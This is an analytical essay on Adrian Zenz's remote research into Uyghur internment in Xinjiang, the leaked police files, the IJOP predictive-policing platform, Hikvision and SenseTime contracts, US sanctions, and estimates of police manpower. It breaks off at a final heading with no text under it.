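# Adrian Zenz's Xinjiang research and the debate over AI surveillance and authoritarian rule

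## Zenz's evidence from Xinjiang and how far it can be trusted

Adrian Zenz is a German anthropologist who documents China's mass internment and policing of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people, in the northwestern region of Xinjiang. He works remotely, using recruitment adverts, budgets, construction bids and leaked police files. The US government has cited his findings, China has sanctioned him, and other writers have used his evidence to argue about predictive policing, facial recognition companies and whether artificial intelligence helps authoritarian governments keep power. Zenz has published little on AI itself, so those arguments mainly take documents and numbers from his work. How far these can be trusted depends on where the documents came from and how he interprets them.

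Zenz earned his doctorate at Cambridge, where he studied Tibetan education. ChinaFile's *Adrian Zenz* (2018), an author biography, credits him with fieldwork in western China, but that fieldwork did not extend to Xinjiang. Katrina Northrop reported in The Wire China in 2022 that he had been to Xinjiang once, as a tourist, some 15 years earlier. He began researching the region as a side project while doing IT work and teaching research methods at a theological college in Germany. In 2019 he joined the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, a non-profit in Washington, which let him do research full-time. He is now its director of China studies.

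The events Zenz studies go back to 2009. *From Xinjiang to the Front Lines of Syria* (Feng, 2026) recounts how, that June, false rumours of rape at a toy factory in southern China started a brawl between workers from the Han majority and newly hired Uyghurs, in which two Uyghur men died. Riots followed in July in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. In 2014 President Xi Jinping toured the region and declared a "People's War on Terror". Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary in 2016, and mass internment began the next year.

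The government calls the internment facilities Vocational Skills Education and Training Centres, though most outside researchers call them re-education camps. They were part of a much larger policing system. Grid management divides a city into small zones, each with its own staff and monitoring. Thousands of convenience police stations, small street-level posts each responsible for a fixed zone, opened from 2016. Assistant police, contract staff ranked below regular officers, patrolled, staffed checkpoints and searched phones. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system, combines records on residents and flags people for officers to investigate or detain. Local officials who receive its alerts, or push notifications, must check, question or detain the person named. This is a form of predictive policing, the use of data to choose people or places for police action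 before any crime is known.

### From an official phrase to a camp

Zenz starts by finding the exact term that officials use for a policy, which can take a while because they use a lot of jargon and change it from year to year. He searches for the term and archives every government page that comes up, in case the authorities delete it. Then he looks for the same policy at other levels of government, and for individual cases in propaganda stories and witness statements. The Wire China reports that this method led him in 2018 to 73 procurement bids for re-education facilities, worth about $100 million in total. Such bids included requirements for walls, watchtowers, surveillance systems and armed police posts.

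In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz (2022) combines several kinds of evidence about a camp in Konasheher, a county near the city of Kashgar. He begins with a construction bid for a "Legal System Transformation Through Education School" behind the county's new detention centre. Satellite images show building work on the site by May 2017, and later four large buildings, each with its own fenced yard. An escape-prevention plan from the hacked police files refers to four study areas, A to D. A staffing list assigns officers to four floors in each area, which matches the four-storey buildings in the images. A retired Han police officer who served in Xinjiang in 2018 testified that the centres there operated just like criminal detention centres. The internal files and witness testimony are needed to establish how the camp worked, because the bid shows only what the county planned to build and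 the satellite images cannot show who was inside.

Official language provides another link, because Chinese officials repeat binding set phrases from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom, so a phrase can be used to trace an order. Chen demanded the "absolute security" of camps and prisons under a numbered slogan, "4+2". Nearly the same wording about security appears in a region-wide directive, and Konasheher's camp manuals repeat the slogan and attribute the requirement to Chen by name.

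In July 2026 Zenz named the procedure Investigative Policy Analysis in an article for the journal *Qualitative Research*. A summary from his employer, the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, titled *New Methodological Framework by VOC’s Dr. Adrian Zenz Exposes CCP’s Secretive Atrocities*, describes it as "long-distance digital forensics". The method takes the open-ended immersion of ethnography, which normally means studying people by living among them, and applies it to documents to reconstruct a policy that the state conceals. In ChinaFile's *Return of the Pekingologist* (2026), an essay based on the article, Zenz says the method is needed because China's data security laws now treat routine data-gathering inside the country as potential espionage, and he compares the result to the Cold War.

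Other scholars who use this method are wary of it. Andrew Fischer, an expert on development in western China, told The Wire China that material from the Chinese internet needs "a huge grain of salt". Robert Barnett, who studies Tibet with similar methods, said the risk was over-interpretation, especially in a political climate where readers want to find forced labour or internal conflict. Search results also depend on the keywords a researcher picks and on what censors have left online. The leaks matter so much to Zenz's case because they don't depend on either.

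### The leaks

Zenz's findings on Xinjiang rely mainly on six sets of internal documents. He has analysed all six, but he did not obtain or publish all of them himself.

| Leak | First published | Contents | Source and publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Cables | November 2019 | A classified directive on running and guarding the camps, plus four short bulletins | Anonymous source in Xinjiang, through the Uyghur exile Asiye Abdulaheb; International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, with an analysis by Zenz |
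| Xinjiang QQ Files | 2019 | About 25,000 files from local work groups, including lists of residents with their internment status | Zenz, through social networks that local officials used, without hacking |
| Karakax List | February 2020 | A spreadsheet on 311 interned people, with reasons for holding or releasing each | Anonymous source, again through Abdulaheb; Zenz and several news outlets |
| Urumqi Police Database | January 2021 | About 250 million data entries from city and regional police | Anonymous source, leak or hack unclear; The Intercept |
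| Xinjiang Papers | November 2019 in part, late 2021 in full | Classified speeches and policy documents from central and regional leaders | Anonymous source through intermediaries; *The New York Times*, then Zenz through the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London |
| Xinjiang Police Files | 2022 | Speeches, camp security manuals, residents' records and photographs from two counties | Anonymous hacker; Zenz |

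The leaked documents come from different levels of government and vary in quality. The Xinjiang Papers come from the top of the state and the QQ Files from townships. The main China Cables document carries an official stamp, while the Karakax List is an unsigned, undated PDF without official formatting. The list's credibility rests on the detail of its entries, many of which give only "untrustworthy" as the reason for detention. Janata Weekly's *The Idea of the ‘Uyghur Genocide’ and the Realities of Xinjiang*, a hostile account, objects that the China Cables and the Karakax List both reached Zenz through one exile and that only other exiles and sympathetic scholars vouched for them. Both did reach him through one exile, but the later hack weakens the rest of the objection, at least for the Cables. Camp instructions from Konasheher, which reached Zenz by a different path, cover every escape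 scenario that the Cables directive lists, from classes to toilet breaks.

### The Xinjiang Police Files

Zenz's largest source is a set of files from a stranger who had broken into police computers in Konasheher and in Tekes, a county further north. The hacker offered him the files on the sole condition of anonymity. Zenz writes that he took no part in the hacking or the decryption. The files date from the 2000s to the end of 2018. In one speech transcript, Chen tells police to shoot dead anyone who runs even a few steps. Under the camp manuals, armed officers must shoot dead escaping detainees who ignore a verbal warning.

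Spreadsheets in the cache hold personal details on about 286,000 people in Konasheher, almost everyone in the county. To estimate how many were in custody, Zenz's team wrote a script that pulled ID numbers and detention records from 454 spreadsheets. It found 184,803 adults from ethnic minorities. For about 23,447 of them, or 12.7 percent, at least one entry indicated internment, such as a detention date, the name of a facility or a prison sentence. Requiring two such entries lowered the count to about 22,762, or 12.3 percent. Zenz allows for a limited number of errors in both directions. The rate covers camps, detention centres and prisons together, and IJOP had flagged a little over 10,000 of the people counted. Zenz also puts the county's rate at over 64 times China's national imprisonment rate, but a like-for-like ratio would be lower because the national figure leaves out people in detention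 centres.

The cache also contains 5,074 photographs that police took in stations and detention centres between January and July 2018. ID numbers in the filenames link 4,989 of them to names in the spreadsheets. For 2,884 of these people, the records contain at least two signs of internment. The youngest was 15 that year and the oldest 73.

To authenticate the files, Zenz first checked whether they agreed with each other. Photographs from the same place and day, viewed in timestamp order, show the same wall marks, doors and bars. Chinese ID numbers encode birth date and sex, so he could sort the faces by both. A few faces did not match their numbers, including young children with an older adult's number, but he considers such mismatches normal for Xinjiang's records. He then searched outside data and found 209 of the photographed people's ID numbers there.

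The matches are weaker evidence than they appear, because 195 of the 209 were to the QQ Files, which Zenz had obtained himself. Of the other 14, nine were to government web pages, three to an unsecured database belonging to SenseNets, a facial recognition company, and two to the Xinjiang Victims Database, a public register of detainees. Zenz argues that so little overlap with public data counts against forgery, since a forger would have reused numbers already in circulation. That is reasonable, though a large overlap would presumably have counted as confirmation too.

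The individual matches are more persuasive than the total. The public register's entry for Tunsagul Nurmemet, a 21-year-old nursing mother, agrees with the police files on her occupation, town, house number and month of detention. But it gives a different village and last places her in a camp, while the police files record a 16-year sentence. One would expect small disagreements like these between two genuine records made separately.

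The speeches are harder to check because they are plain Word documents. Public reports confirm that Chen and the minister of public security, Zhao Kezhi, spoke at events in Urumqi in June 2018. Chen's account of Zhao's remarks matches Zhao's own text, but that text came from the same hack. Checks by people outside Zenz's team offer some reassurance. Thirteen media organisations, including the BBC and *Le Monde*, did their own checks on the files, and *Der Spiegel* matched a photograph of the Tekes detention centre to its location on satellite images.

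Zenz concedes that someone who wanted to discredit research on Xinjiang could leak forgeries built from public evidence, and that these might pass both kinds of test. He argues, however, that only the Chinese government could have produced so much non-public material, including hundreds of police portraits and images of the inside of a police command centre. This argument is convincing for the spreadsheets and photographs, but less so for any single text, because one false document could be hidden in a genuine cache. Claims that depend on a particular sentence of Chen's therefore deserve more caution than the internment rate does.

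### Disputes over his reliability

James Millward of Georgetown University, a leading authority on the region, told The Wire China that Zenz's research is "creative, systematic and convincing". Critics have focused on his estimate that about a million people were interned. His first estimate, in May 2018, ranged from 100,000 to just over a million, and according to the encyclopedia article *Adrian Zenz* it relied on documents from Istiqlal, a Uyghur exile outlet in Turkey. *The Patient Labor of Assimilation*, a 2026 essay by Grose, a China scholar with no tie to Zenz's employer, explains the calculation. According to leaked police figures, 892,000 people were in detention across 68 counties in spring 2018. From these figures Zenz calculated a detention rate of 12.3 percent for counties where minorities form the majority, then assumed a rate of 10 percent for minorities across the region.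 In 2019 he raised his estimate to as many as 1.5 million, a figure he called speculative.

An anonymous paper attacked the 2018 method. South China Morning Post's *Anonymous Xinjiang report attracts angst, agreement in questioning 'genocide' definition* quotes a scholar fluent in Uyghur and Mandarin who was "shocked" by that paper's own lack of rigour. The Konasheher records, a different source, later gave nearly the same rate as the 68 counties. They cannot settle the regional total, because Konasheher is over 90 percent Uyghur, unlike much of Xinjiang. Grose says the million figure is "plausible but remains unverifiable", which seems right. He also found support for the scale of detention, independent of Zenz, in posts by police officers from other provinces about their work on assignment in Xinjiang. One described a detention centre built for 1,000 people that held more than 3,600.

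The Police Files stop in 2018, near the peak of internment, so they are good evidence about 2017 and 2018 but little evidence of how Xinjiang's police work now. Officials closed the camps in 2019. ICIJ (2026), which published the China Cables, reported research that credits the closures partly to outside exposure, though Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader* notes that experts disagree about how much exposure mattered. Prison has since replaced the camps. Grose cites official statistics of 540,826 prosecutions in Xinjiang from 2017 to 2021, which include ordinary crime, and a 2025 estimate that some 459,000 people with sentences of five years or more are still in custody. Newer internal files are scarce. In October 2019, months after Zenz first used the QQ Files, the regional authorities ordered local offices to move such data offline.

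Zenz's politics are another reason for caution. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation exists to oppose communism, and its publicity makes stronger claims than his scholarship. His journal article refers to "perhaps over a million members of ethnic groups", while the foundation's summary of it, *Xinjiang Police Files*, says without qualification that China detained "over one million Uyghurs". Zenz is also an advocate, and his *Select Committee Written Testimony* (2023) to a committee of the US Congress combined evidence, an assessment of genocide and policy recommendations. He is an evangelical Christian and told The Wire China that he feels "used by God to work for good", but he denies that faith distorts his conclusions and says he corrects errors when people point them out. Readers can check much of the work because the University of Vienna hosts the original documents he cites,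 except for files with sensitive personal data.

His interpretations are more open to dispute than his documents. In 2020, for example, he used official statistics to argue that coercive birth control was suppressing the Uyghur population, and he has called the policy genocide. The Star's *The data access challenge in China* (2025) quotes Barry Sautman, a Hong Kong academic sceptical of the Western claims, who agrees that birth control was a major cause of the fall in births but also cites longer schooling and later marriage. Neither side can now test this properly because Xinjiang has stopped publishing birth rates by ethnicity, and Sautman calls Beijing's restrictions on research "self-defeating". Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes the repression as crimes against humanity, which, unlike genocide, do not require proof of intent to destroy a group.

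Beijing has generally called the accusations "vicious lies". In October 2026 it also answered the Investigative Policy Analysis article directly, in the China News Service commentary *把涉疆谎言写成“论文”，就成事实了？* ("If you write Xinjiang lies up as a 'paper', do they become facts?") (Sun, 2026). Sun names the article and argues that ethnography requires living among people, whereas Zenz only reads about them. Sun also argues that Zenz assumes a hidden policy of oppression and then collects evidence for it, and that checking sources against each other proves nothing if one biased person has selected them all.

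The first objection is fair about the word "ethnography", but it doesn't challenge the documents. As for the second, Zenz did change his mind on at least one large question. He used to treat China's talk of terrorism as a cover for other aims, but after reading Chen's speeches he concluded that the leaders largely believed it and had become paranoid. The third objection has some force against the 195 matches to Zenz's own files and much less against work by newsrooms and by Grose. Sun also calls Zenz a racist, but doesn't mention the Police Files or identify a forged document.

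The commentary does address one concrete case, Zenz's use of the official term for cotton-picking as a search keyword. It argues that he has relabelled ordinary seasonal work as forced labour and that every transfer of workers is voluntary. For evidence outside Zenz's research on whether transfers are voluntary, Grose quotes a diary released by a Beijing publisher in 2020 and written by Shao Xiangli, an official posted to a Xinjiang village. In March 2018 Shao, who had to fill a quota of labour transfers, wrote that seven or eight villagers had come to see him in one day and "Nobody is willing to participate".

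## Predictive policing in Xinjiang and the companies that supplied it

A 2018 case in the Xinjiang Police Files shows how IJOP could lead to an arrest. In Konasheher, a Hikvision camera captured the number plate of a Uyghur man's car. Software compared the plate with a database, matched it to the driver's ID number and sent the nearest police station an alert marking him for "immediate arrest". The police wanted him because he had links abroad. IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance technology, found the case, and Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) reported it. Hikvision, which the Chinese state controls, is the world's largest surveillance company.

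Only the first step, reading characters from an image, needed anything like AI, and the rest was a database lookup. Since about 2017, police had been under orders to question every Uyghur who had travelled abroad and to put into a camp anyone they could not clear of suspected terrorism. They used the camera and database to find a man who was already under suspicion. How well the term "predictive policing" fits IJOP depends on whether the rest of the system worked this way.

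### What goes into IJOP and what comes out

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is the most detailed account of the system. The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that officials use to communicate with IJOP, and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. The researchers examined the app's menus and source code, but they had no login and never connected to the central servers. The study is therefore good evidence of what officials had to collect and investigate, but much weaker evidence of how the central system chose people.

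Some of the data come from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and records of electricity use, petrol stations and parcel deliveries. Officials enter the rest, including a person's height, blood type and political affiliation, during home visits and street stops. They also use the app to record whether the person belongs to one of 36 "person types" of special interest or uses any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks, which people use to get around censorship. IJOP links all of this to the person's national ID number.

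IJOP sends an official an "investigative mission" when its data show something irregular, such as a person using more electricity than "normal", leaving their home district without permission or driving a car registered to someone else. The official investigates and records on a form whether the person seems suspicious. Human Rights Watch found that much of this appeared to run on simple if-then rules, but it could not tell how far the central system used more advanced algorithms. The state-owned defence group CETC, which built IJOP and is also Hikvision's parent, had advertised a more ambitious program in 2016 that would predict terrorism from everyday behaviour.

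In June 2017 the regional Party committee's command for the crackdown used the bulletins in the China Cables to pass results from the central system, IJOP, to local officials. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports 4,122 people who had used the same ID card to open and close an account at least three times. Bulletin No. 2 reports 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. The Chinese government responded to the leak by saying that no such documents or orders existed, but linguists and other experts verified the documents, as ICIJ reported.

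According to Bulletin No. 14, IJOP flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
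| Unaccounted for | 419 | 2% |

The bulletin has no line for people whom officials investigated and cleared. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that the authorities thought almost everyone flagged was worth detaining. The figures support this if one includes the people whom officials could not yet detain, which brings the share to about 90 percent. But the week was probably not typical, because internments peaked that spring and summer.

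The bulletin also lists problems with the data. Some people had moved away, some phones were registered under false names, and some of the documents in use belonged to dead people. The command called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and ordered more searching rather than doubting the flags.

### Was it prediction?

"Predictive policing" can refer to different procedures. A fixed rule flags anyone who meets a condition that an official has written down, such as closing three accounts. A statistical risk score uses past cases to estimate how likely a person is to do a specific thing. Its developers must define that thing and supply examples of people who did it, and they can later compare the scores with what happened. An order to detain everyone in a category requires no estimate about any individual.

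Bulletin No. 14 contains the closest thing to a risk score in the bulletins. It tells prefectures to choose between criminal detention, a camp, interrogation and lighter controls according to the "harmful weights" of the tags on each person. Several tags together could mean a harsher measure. This is a scoring system of some kind, but the bulletin does not explain where the weights came from, and officials could have set them by judgement, without statistics.

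The Karakax List allows a better test because it records the reasons for each person. In *The Karakax List*, Zenz (2020) identified 484 people who had been in re-education: the 311 whose cases officials were reviewing and 173 others, such as relatives. He sorted the recorded reasons into eight overlapping groups. Breaking birth-control rules was the most common reason, followed by being "untrustworthy", religion and links abroad. An IJOP push notification came sixth, just ahead of committing a formal crime.

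Detaining someone for a birth-control violation applies a fixed rule to their past. The label "untrustworthy" was closer to an order to detain a category of people. Officials gave it to 116 people, and for 98 of them the label included their decade of birth, as in "untrustworthy person born in the 90s". For 88 it was effectively the only reason for detention. In one such case, the reviewing official wrote that the person had no extreme religious thinking. Another person was in a camp for applying for a passport without leaving the country, and their file included the note "nothing unusual". None of these entries resembles a statistical estimate of what someone would do.

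When deciding whom to release, officials distinguished between detainees largely by their associations. They assessed each detainee's relatives, neighbours and sources of religious knowledge, and having many relatives in detention counted against a person. About three-quarters of the 311 eventually received a release verdict, which often meant close monitoring or factory work. IJOP also flagged people for their connections. In the Police Files, Zenz found the record of Rahile Omer, a girl detained at 14 after a push notification. The system had classed her as a "Type 12 person", someone connected to an existing police case. Police had already detained her father, an official.

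The Karakax List probably understates IJOP's role, because an alert may have started a case for which an official later recorded a more specific reason. In Konasheher, IJOP had flagged over 40 percent of the people in custody. The list is also not a random sample, because all 311 people had relatives who had gone abroad and not returned. Even with these limitations, a reason such as a person's birth year is not a prediction of what that person will do.

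Zenz attributes such loose criteria to political paranoia, a term from genocide scholarship for a hysterical assessment of a threat that has some basis in fact. A few Uyghurs had carried out violent attacks, and he argues that leaders came to see the whole population as dangerous. The harsh measures they took out of fear then made them more afraid. In May 2017 Chen Quanguo told officials not to release detainees, because problems would follow at once and some people might not be reformed even after five years. *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) similarly required officials to put people into "concentrated training" if they could not immediately rule out suspicion.

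There are explanations other than paranoia. Zenz accepts that the state also wanted to assimilate Uyghurs. In a 2021 analysis published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), Michael Clarke describes the surveillance as "social sorting", which assigns people penalties according to the category they fall into. Lower officials may have been protecting themselves. Inspectors reprimanded one Konasheher township for waiting eight days after a nursing mother's one-year exemption from detention ended before investigating her. Officials facing such inspections had reason to detain too many people, whether or not they believed in the threat. The paranoia thesis is therefore more convincing for Chen, whose speeches are on record, than for the thousands of officials below him.

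A hypothetical calculation shows what an exaggerated threat does to accuracy. Suppose that 1 adult in 1,000 was planning violence, a figure invented for the example, and that the authorities interned 12.5 percent of adults, about the rate in Konasheher. Among 100,000 adults there would be 100 people planning violence and 12,500 detainees. Even if the police caught all 100, the share of detainees correctly chosen would be

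100 ÷ 12,500 = 0.8 percent.

At least 99.2 percent of the detainees would be held by mistake. A better algorithm could not lower this minimum, which depends only on how many people are dangerous and how many the state locks up. If officials believed that 1 adult in 10 was dangerous, however, then by their estimate up to 80 percent of the detainees could be dangerous. In these terms, Zenz's thesis is that Xinjiang's leaders greatly overestimated the base rate, the share of dangerous people in the population.

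Yang (2019), writing in the *Financial Times*, argued that a state that doesn't care about accuracy doesn't need AI. A model for spotting terrorists is useful only if someone defines what counts as a terrorist and tries to avoid flagging the wrong people. Yang saw no sign of that in Xinjiang and no evidence that IJOP used AI to make decisions about individuals. Edward Schwarck, an Oxford doctoral researcher quoted in the article, called the project social engineering rather than policing.

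This argument seems right about the decision to intern people but is less convincing about finding them, since police who are willing to detain innocent people still have to know where they are. Yang acknowledges that AI helped collect data, for instance through facial recognition, and considers the collection more devastating than the processing. The "harmful weights" also suggest that officials wanted to rank people by danger, even if they had little interest in sparing the harmless, so they might have had a use for a real risk score.

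In its 2017 national AI plan, quoted in The China Story's *AI Dreams and Authoritarian Nightmares*, the Chinese government promised technology that could forecast threats to social stability. That year, CETC and the police opened a big-data laboratory in Urumqi, which made grants to 16 recipients. The leaked files are too old to show whether IJOP has since acquired a working predictive model.

### Hikvision

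Little of the evidence on the companies comes from Zenz. In July 2020 he told Canadian MPs that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, had researched the companies more extensively than he had. According to the record on openparliament.ca (2020), he had specific information on Huawei and on Nuctech, another Chinese technology company, and referred the MPs to IPVM for information on Hikvision, which he called "strongly implicated".

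The main evidence is a set of contracts. Healy's white paper for IPVM, *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, describes five police projects that Hikvision took on in 2017, together worth about $275 million. The company agreed to design, build and finance the systems, and then run them for years.

| Place | Approximate value | What the project included | Hikvision to operate until |
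|---|---|---|---|
| Pishan | $53 million | Facial recognition network, mosques, a re-education camp | 2040 |
| Moyu (Karakax) | $46 million | About 35,000 cameras, all 967 mosques, a re-education camp | 2035 |
| Yutian | $58 million | "Safe city" police system, mosques, a re-education camp | 2034 |
| Urumqi high-tech zone | $73 million | About 30,000 cameras, data centres, checkpoints, drones | 2028 |
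| Lop | $55 million | Regional surveillance system, video analysis centre | Not stated |

Moyu is the Chinese name for Karakax, the county in Zenz's list, so Hikvision contracted to monitor the mosques in a county where officials interned people for their religion. The contract doesn't show that officials used its cameras to put anyone on the list. A camera at a mosque can record who attends, but the list's notes on whether people prayed at mealtimes must have come from another source. The number-plate case is stronger evidence because it connects a Hikvision camera to an order to arrest a particular man.

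Hikvision also sold ethnicity detection. In 2019 IPVM found a camera on the company's Chinese website that could supposedly distinguish Uyghurs from Han with at least 90 percent accuracy, although Hikvision had said that it began phasing out such features in 2018. The company had also co-written three Chinese surveillance standards that included ethnicity as a searchable attribute. A Uyghur detector would be almost useless to police in Karakax, where nearly everyone is Uyghur. It would be more useful elsewhere in China, and Healy cites police tenders for it from Guangxi and Jiangsu, far from Xinjiang. In 2020 Hikvision said its products no longer offered the feature, but The China Project disputed this in *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023).

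Hikvision denies complicity, saying that it does not know how customers use its products and has no control over them after installation. Fraser Sampson, then Britain's surveillance camera commissioner, rejected that answer because the Xinjiang contracts made the company responsible for operations for up to two decades. Hikvision has also accused IPVM of bias and bullying, but that accusation carries less weight because the projects appear in Hikvision's own annual reports.

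Hikvision's other defence is a review it commissioned in 2019 from Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues. The company published one sentence of his findings, which cleared it of knowingly or intentionally committing abuses. In 2023 IPVM obtained a recording of Prosper describing the review to Hikvision's business partners in Australia. According to Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs*, his team had read about 5,000 pages line by line and told Hikvision it was "not going to absolve" the company. Prosper found the Moyu contract the most worrying because it named Uyghurs as a group and covered religious sites. That contract mentions the county's "strong religious atmosphere", according to The Intercept's *Leaked Tape Reveals How Spy Camera Firm Used Ex-U.S. Official*.

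Prosper still did not hold Hikvision responsible. He said the company had missed warning signs and had handed over the finished systems without knowing what the government would do with them. He offered no documents to support this account, which is hard to reconcile with contracts to run the systems until the 2030s. Hikvision replied to Axios by again citing Prosper's published conclusion, while acknowledging "room for further improvement".

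### SenseTime

The case against SenseTime, a facial recognition company that supplies Chinese police, is weaker. In November 2017 it set up a "smart policing" venture called Tangli Technology with Leon, a major surveillance supplier in Xinjiang. It later sold its 51 percent stake to Leon. The *Financial Times*, cited in The China Project's *‘Automated racism’*, described the sale as the first time a major Chinese technology company had opted out of the region. But Leon said that Tangli would continue and that its researchers had mastered the key technologies, so SenseTime's expertise may have stayed with the venture.

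In December 2021, the US Treasury accused a SenseTime subsidiary of developing software to identify Uyghurs and said that its patent applications had highlighted its ability to recognise Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded and said that they reflected a misperception of the company. A patent application is evidence of what a company claims its software can do. Unlike Hikvision's contracts, it doesn't show that the technology was supplied to Xinjiang, and it doesn't connect the technology to an arrest.

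### US restrictions and their limits

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Hikvision, SenseTime and several other surveillance companies on its Entity List, so US firms need a licence to export to them. A June 2021 executive order barred Americans from investing in Hikvision, and the Treasury extended the ban to SenseTime that December. In March 2023 the Commerce Department added five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang to the Entity List. The Intercept noted that their names match the sites of the five police projects. The US communications regulator has also stopped approving new Hikvision equipment. Hikvision sued, but an appeals court upheld most of that ban in 2024.

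SenseTime was still under both the export and the investment restrictions in 2025, and Hikvision was still under US sanctions in September 2026. That month, Kondi (2026) published *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study of surveillance purchasing in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Kondi, who works for C4ADS, a research organisation in Washington, built the dataset from Chinese government and corporate records. Kondi found that the main buyers were police bureaus, which were acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology. They bought largely through domestic distributors, especially China's three biggest telecoms companies, and Hikvision was still a major manufacturer of the equipment.

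Kondi concludes that sanctions on named manufacturers become less effective as China's own industry grows, and recommends measures aimed at distributors and end users as well. Hikvision's continued sales are only partial evidence for this conclusion, because the Entity List restricts what American companies can sell to Hikvision and could never stop Chinese police from buying its cameras. A fairer test would be whether the restrictions made the equipment worse or more expensive, which is hard to tell from purchasing records. Foreign companies remain in the supply chain, so export controls may still have some effect.

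## How much of the surveillance was done by people

In 2017, the year Hikvision took on its five police projects, Xinjiang was also hiring police on a scale unprecedented in China. The region does not publish how many police it employs, but it advertises public jobs online. The adverts give the number of posts, the duties and often the pay. Zenz collected them with James Leibold, who studies China's ethnic policy at La Trobe University in Melbourne. In *Securitizing Xinjiang* (2019), they concluded that the recruitment relied mainly on low-ranking contract staff. Zenz had already presented the main figures, in excerpts from the study, in *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (2018), his testimony to a committee of the US Congress.

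### The hiring drive

In the 12 months after Chen Quanguo took over in August 2016, Xinjiang advertised 100,680 security jobs, 13 times the yearly average for 2009 to 2015. Of these, 86 percent were for assistant police, mostly to staff the new convenience police stations. By March 2017 the government had built or renovated an estimated 7,300 stations, and in the densest parts of Urumqi and Kashgar they stood 300 to 500 metres apart. *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* (Zenz and Leibold 2017) describes most of them as bulletproof concrete posts that also offered umbrellas and phone charging. Chen wanted officers to respond to any sign of trouble in under a minute.

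Job adverts don't show how many people were hired, so Zenz and Leibold had to estimate how large the police force became. They assumed that in 2007 Xinjiang had 75 percent as many police per person as China as a whole, that it later filled 75 percent of the posts it advertised, and that 3 percent of officers left each year.

| Step | Officers or posts |
|---|---|
| Police in 2007 | 21,480 |
| Police posts advertised, 2008 to August 2017 | 140,039 |
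| Posts filled, at 75 percent | 105,029 |
| Total before departures | 126,509 |
| Departures | 13,623 |
| Police in 2017 | 112,886 |

A footnote in the testimony describes the final figure of 112,886 police as the sum of 21,480 and 105,029, but those numbers add up to 126,509. The difference of 13,623 is roughly the number of police who would have left at a rate of 3 percent a year, so the estimate seems sound and the footnote wrong. For some 23.6 million residents, the estimate works out to 478 police per 100,000 people.

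Zenz and Leibold put East Germany's rate in 1989 at 453 police per 100,000 people and China's in 2017 at 212. The Chinese figure doesn't match their own estimate of 2.625 million police nationally, which in a population of about 1.375 billion is 191 per 100,000. The published article evidently kept 212, because Carrdus (2023) cites it for that figure in *Policing East Turkistan*, an explainer for the Uyghur Human Rights Project. With the correction, Xinjiang had 2.5 times the national rate instead of 2.3 times.

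The assumption about filled posts matters more. *Chen Quanguo*, which Zenz and Leibold wrote for China Brief in September 2017, includes some actual hiring results. Nine intakes of assistant police in 2016 filled 86 percent of their posts, but 12 intakes in 2017 filled only 63 percent. If Xinjiang filled 63 percent of the posts from Chen's first year, the rate drops to about 430, which is slightly below East Germany's but at least twice China's.

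The national figure may also be too low, because it applies an assumed growth rate to a 2011 count of uniformed police. A Shandong resident quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China moves ahead with 'mass policing' plan for local communities* estimated that each police station there had six or seven regular officers and perhaps 20 or 30 auxiliaries. If stations across China were like that, the true gap would be much smaller. Xinjiang's surge in hiring is more certain than the ratio. From January to September 2017, Xinjiang advertised 301 assistant police posts per 100,000 people, while Guangdong, a rich coastal province, advertised seven.

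The East German comparison is weaker still. It counts 73,000 regular police but leaves out the Stasi, the secret police, which had 91,000 full-time officers. The Xinjiang figure leaves out the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. Its strength there is unknown, and estimates range from 70,000 to 200,000. Zenz and Leibold warn that their figures cannot be used to compare the two states' power to watch or coerce people.

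### What the police did all day

In 2017 Meng Jianzhu, then the Party's top security official, praised Xinjiang's digital policing and called for more use of big data and AI. Zenz and Leibold concluded that such official assessments "overstate the capabilities of digital policing". They found that the work still depended on large numbers of unarmed assistants, who watched video feeds, patrolled, checked IDs and searched phones for suspicious content. Their evidence came partly from a reporter for the news agency AFP and other visitors, who could see what officers did in the street but could not judge what the police databases could do.

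By 2016 Urumqi had over 160,000 cameras and 1,000 staff to monitor them around the clock. If the staff worked three eight-hour shifts, about 333 people would have been on duty at once, each responsible for 480 cameras. Looking at each feed for ten seconds would have taken 80 minutes, so most cameras had nobody watching them live. Their footage was useful if police already knew where to look, or if software picked something out, as it did with the number plate in Konasheher. Software that could watch every feed would reduce the need for people to monitor them, but officers would still have to stop the people it picked out.

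Far more people worked on the streets than monitored video. Urumqi had divided itself into 6,281 grids, and an estimated 86,000 people helped manage them, including regular officers, assistant police and volunteers in red armbands. That is about 14 people per grid, and 86 for every person monitoring video. Many businesses also had to hire private guards.

### Uyghurs policing Uyghurs

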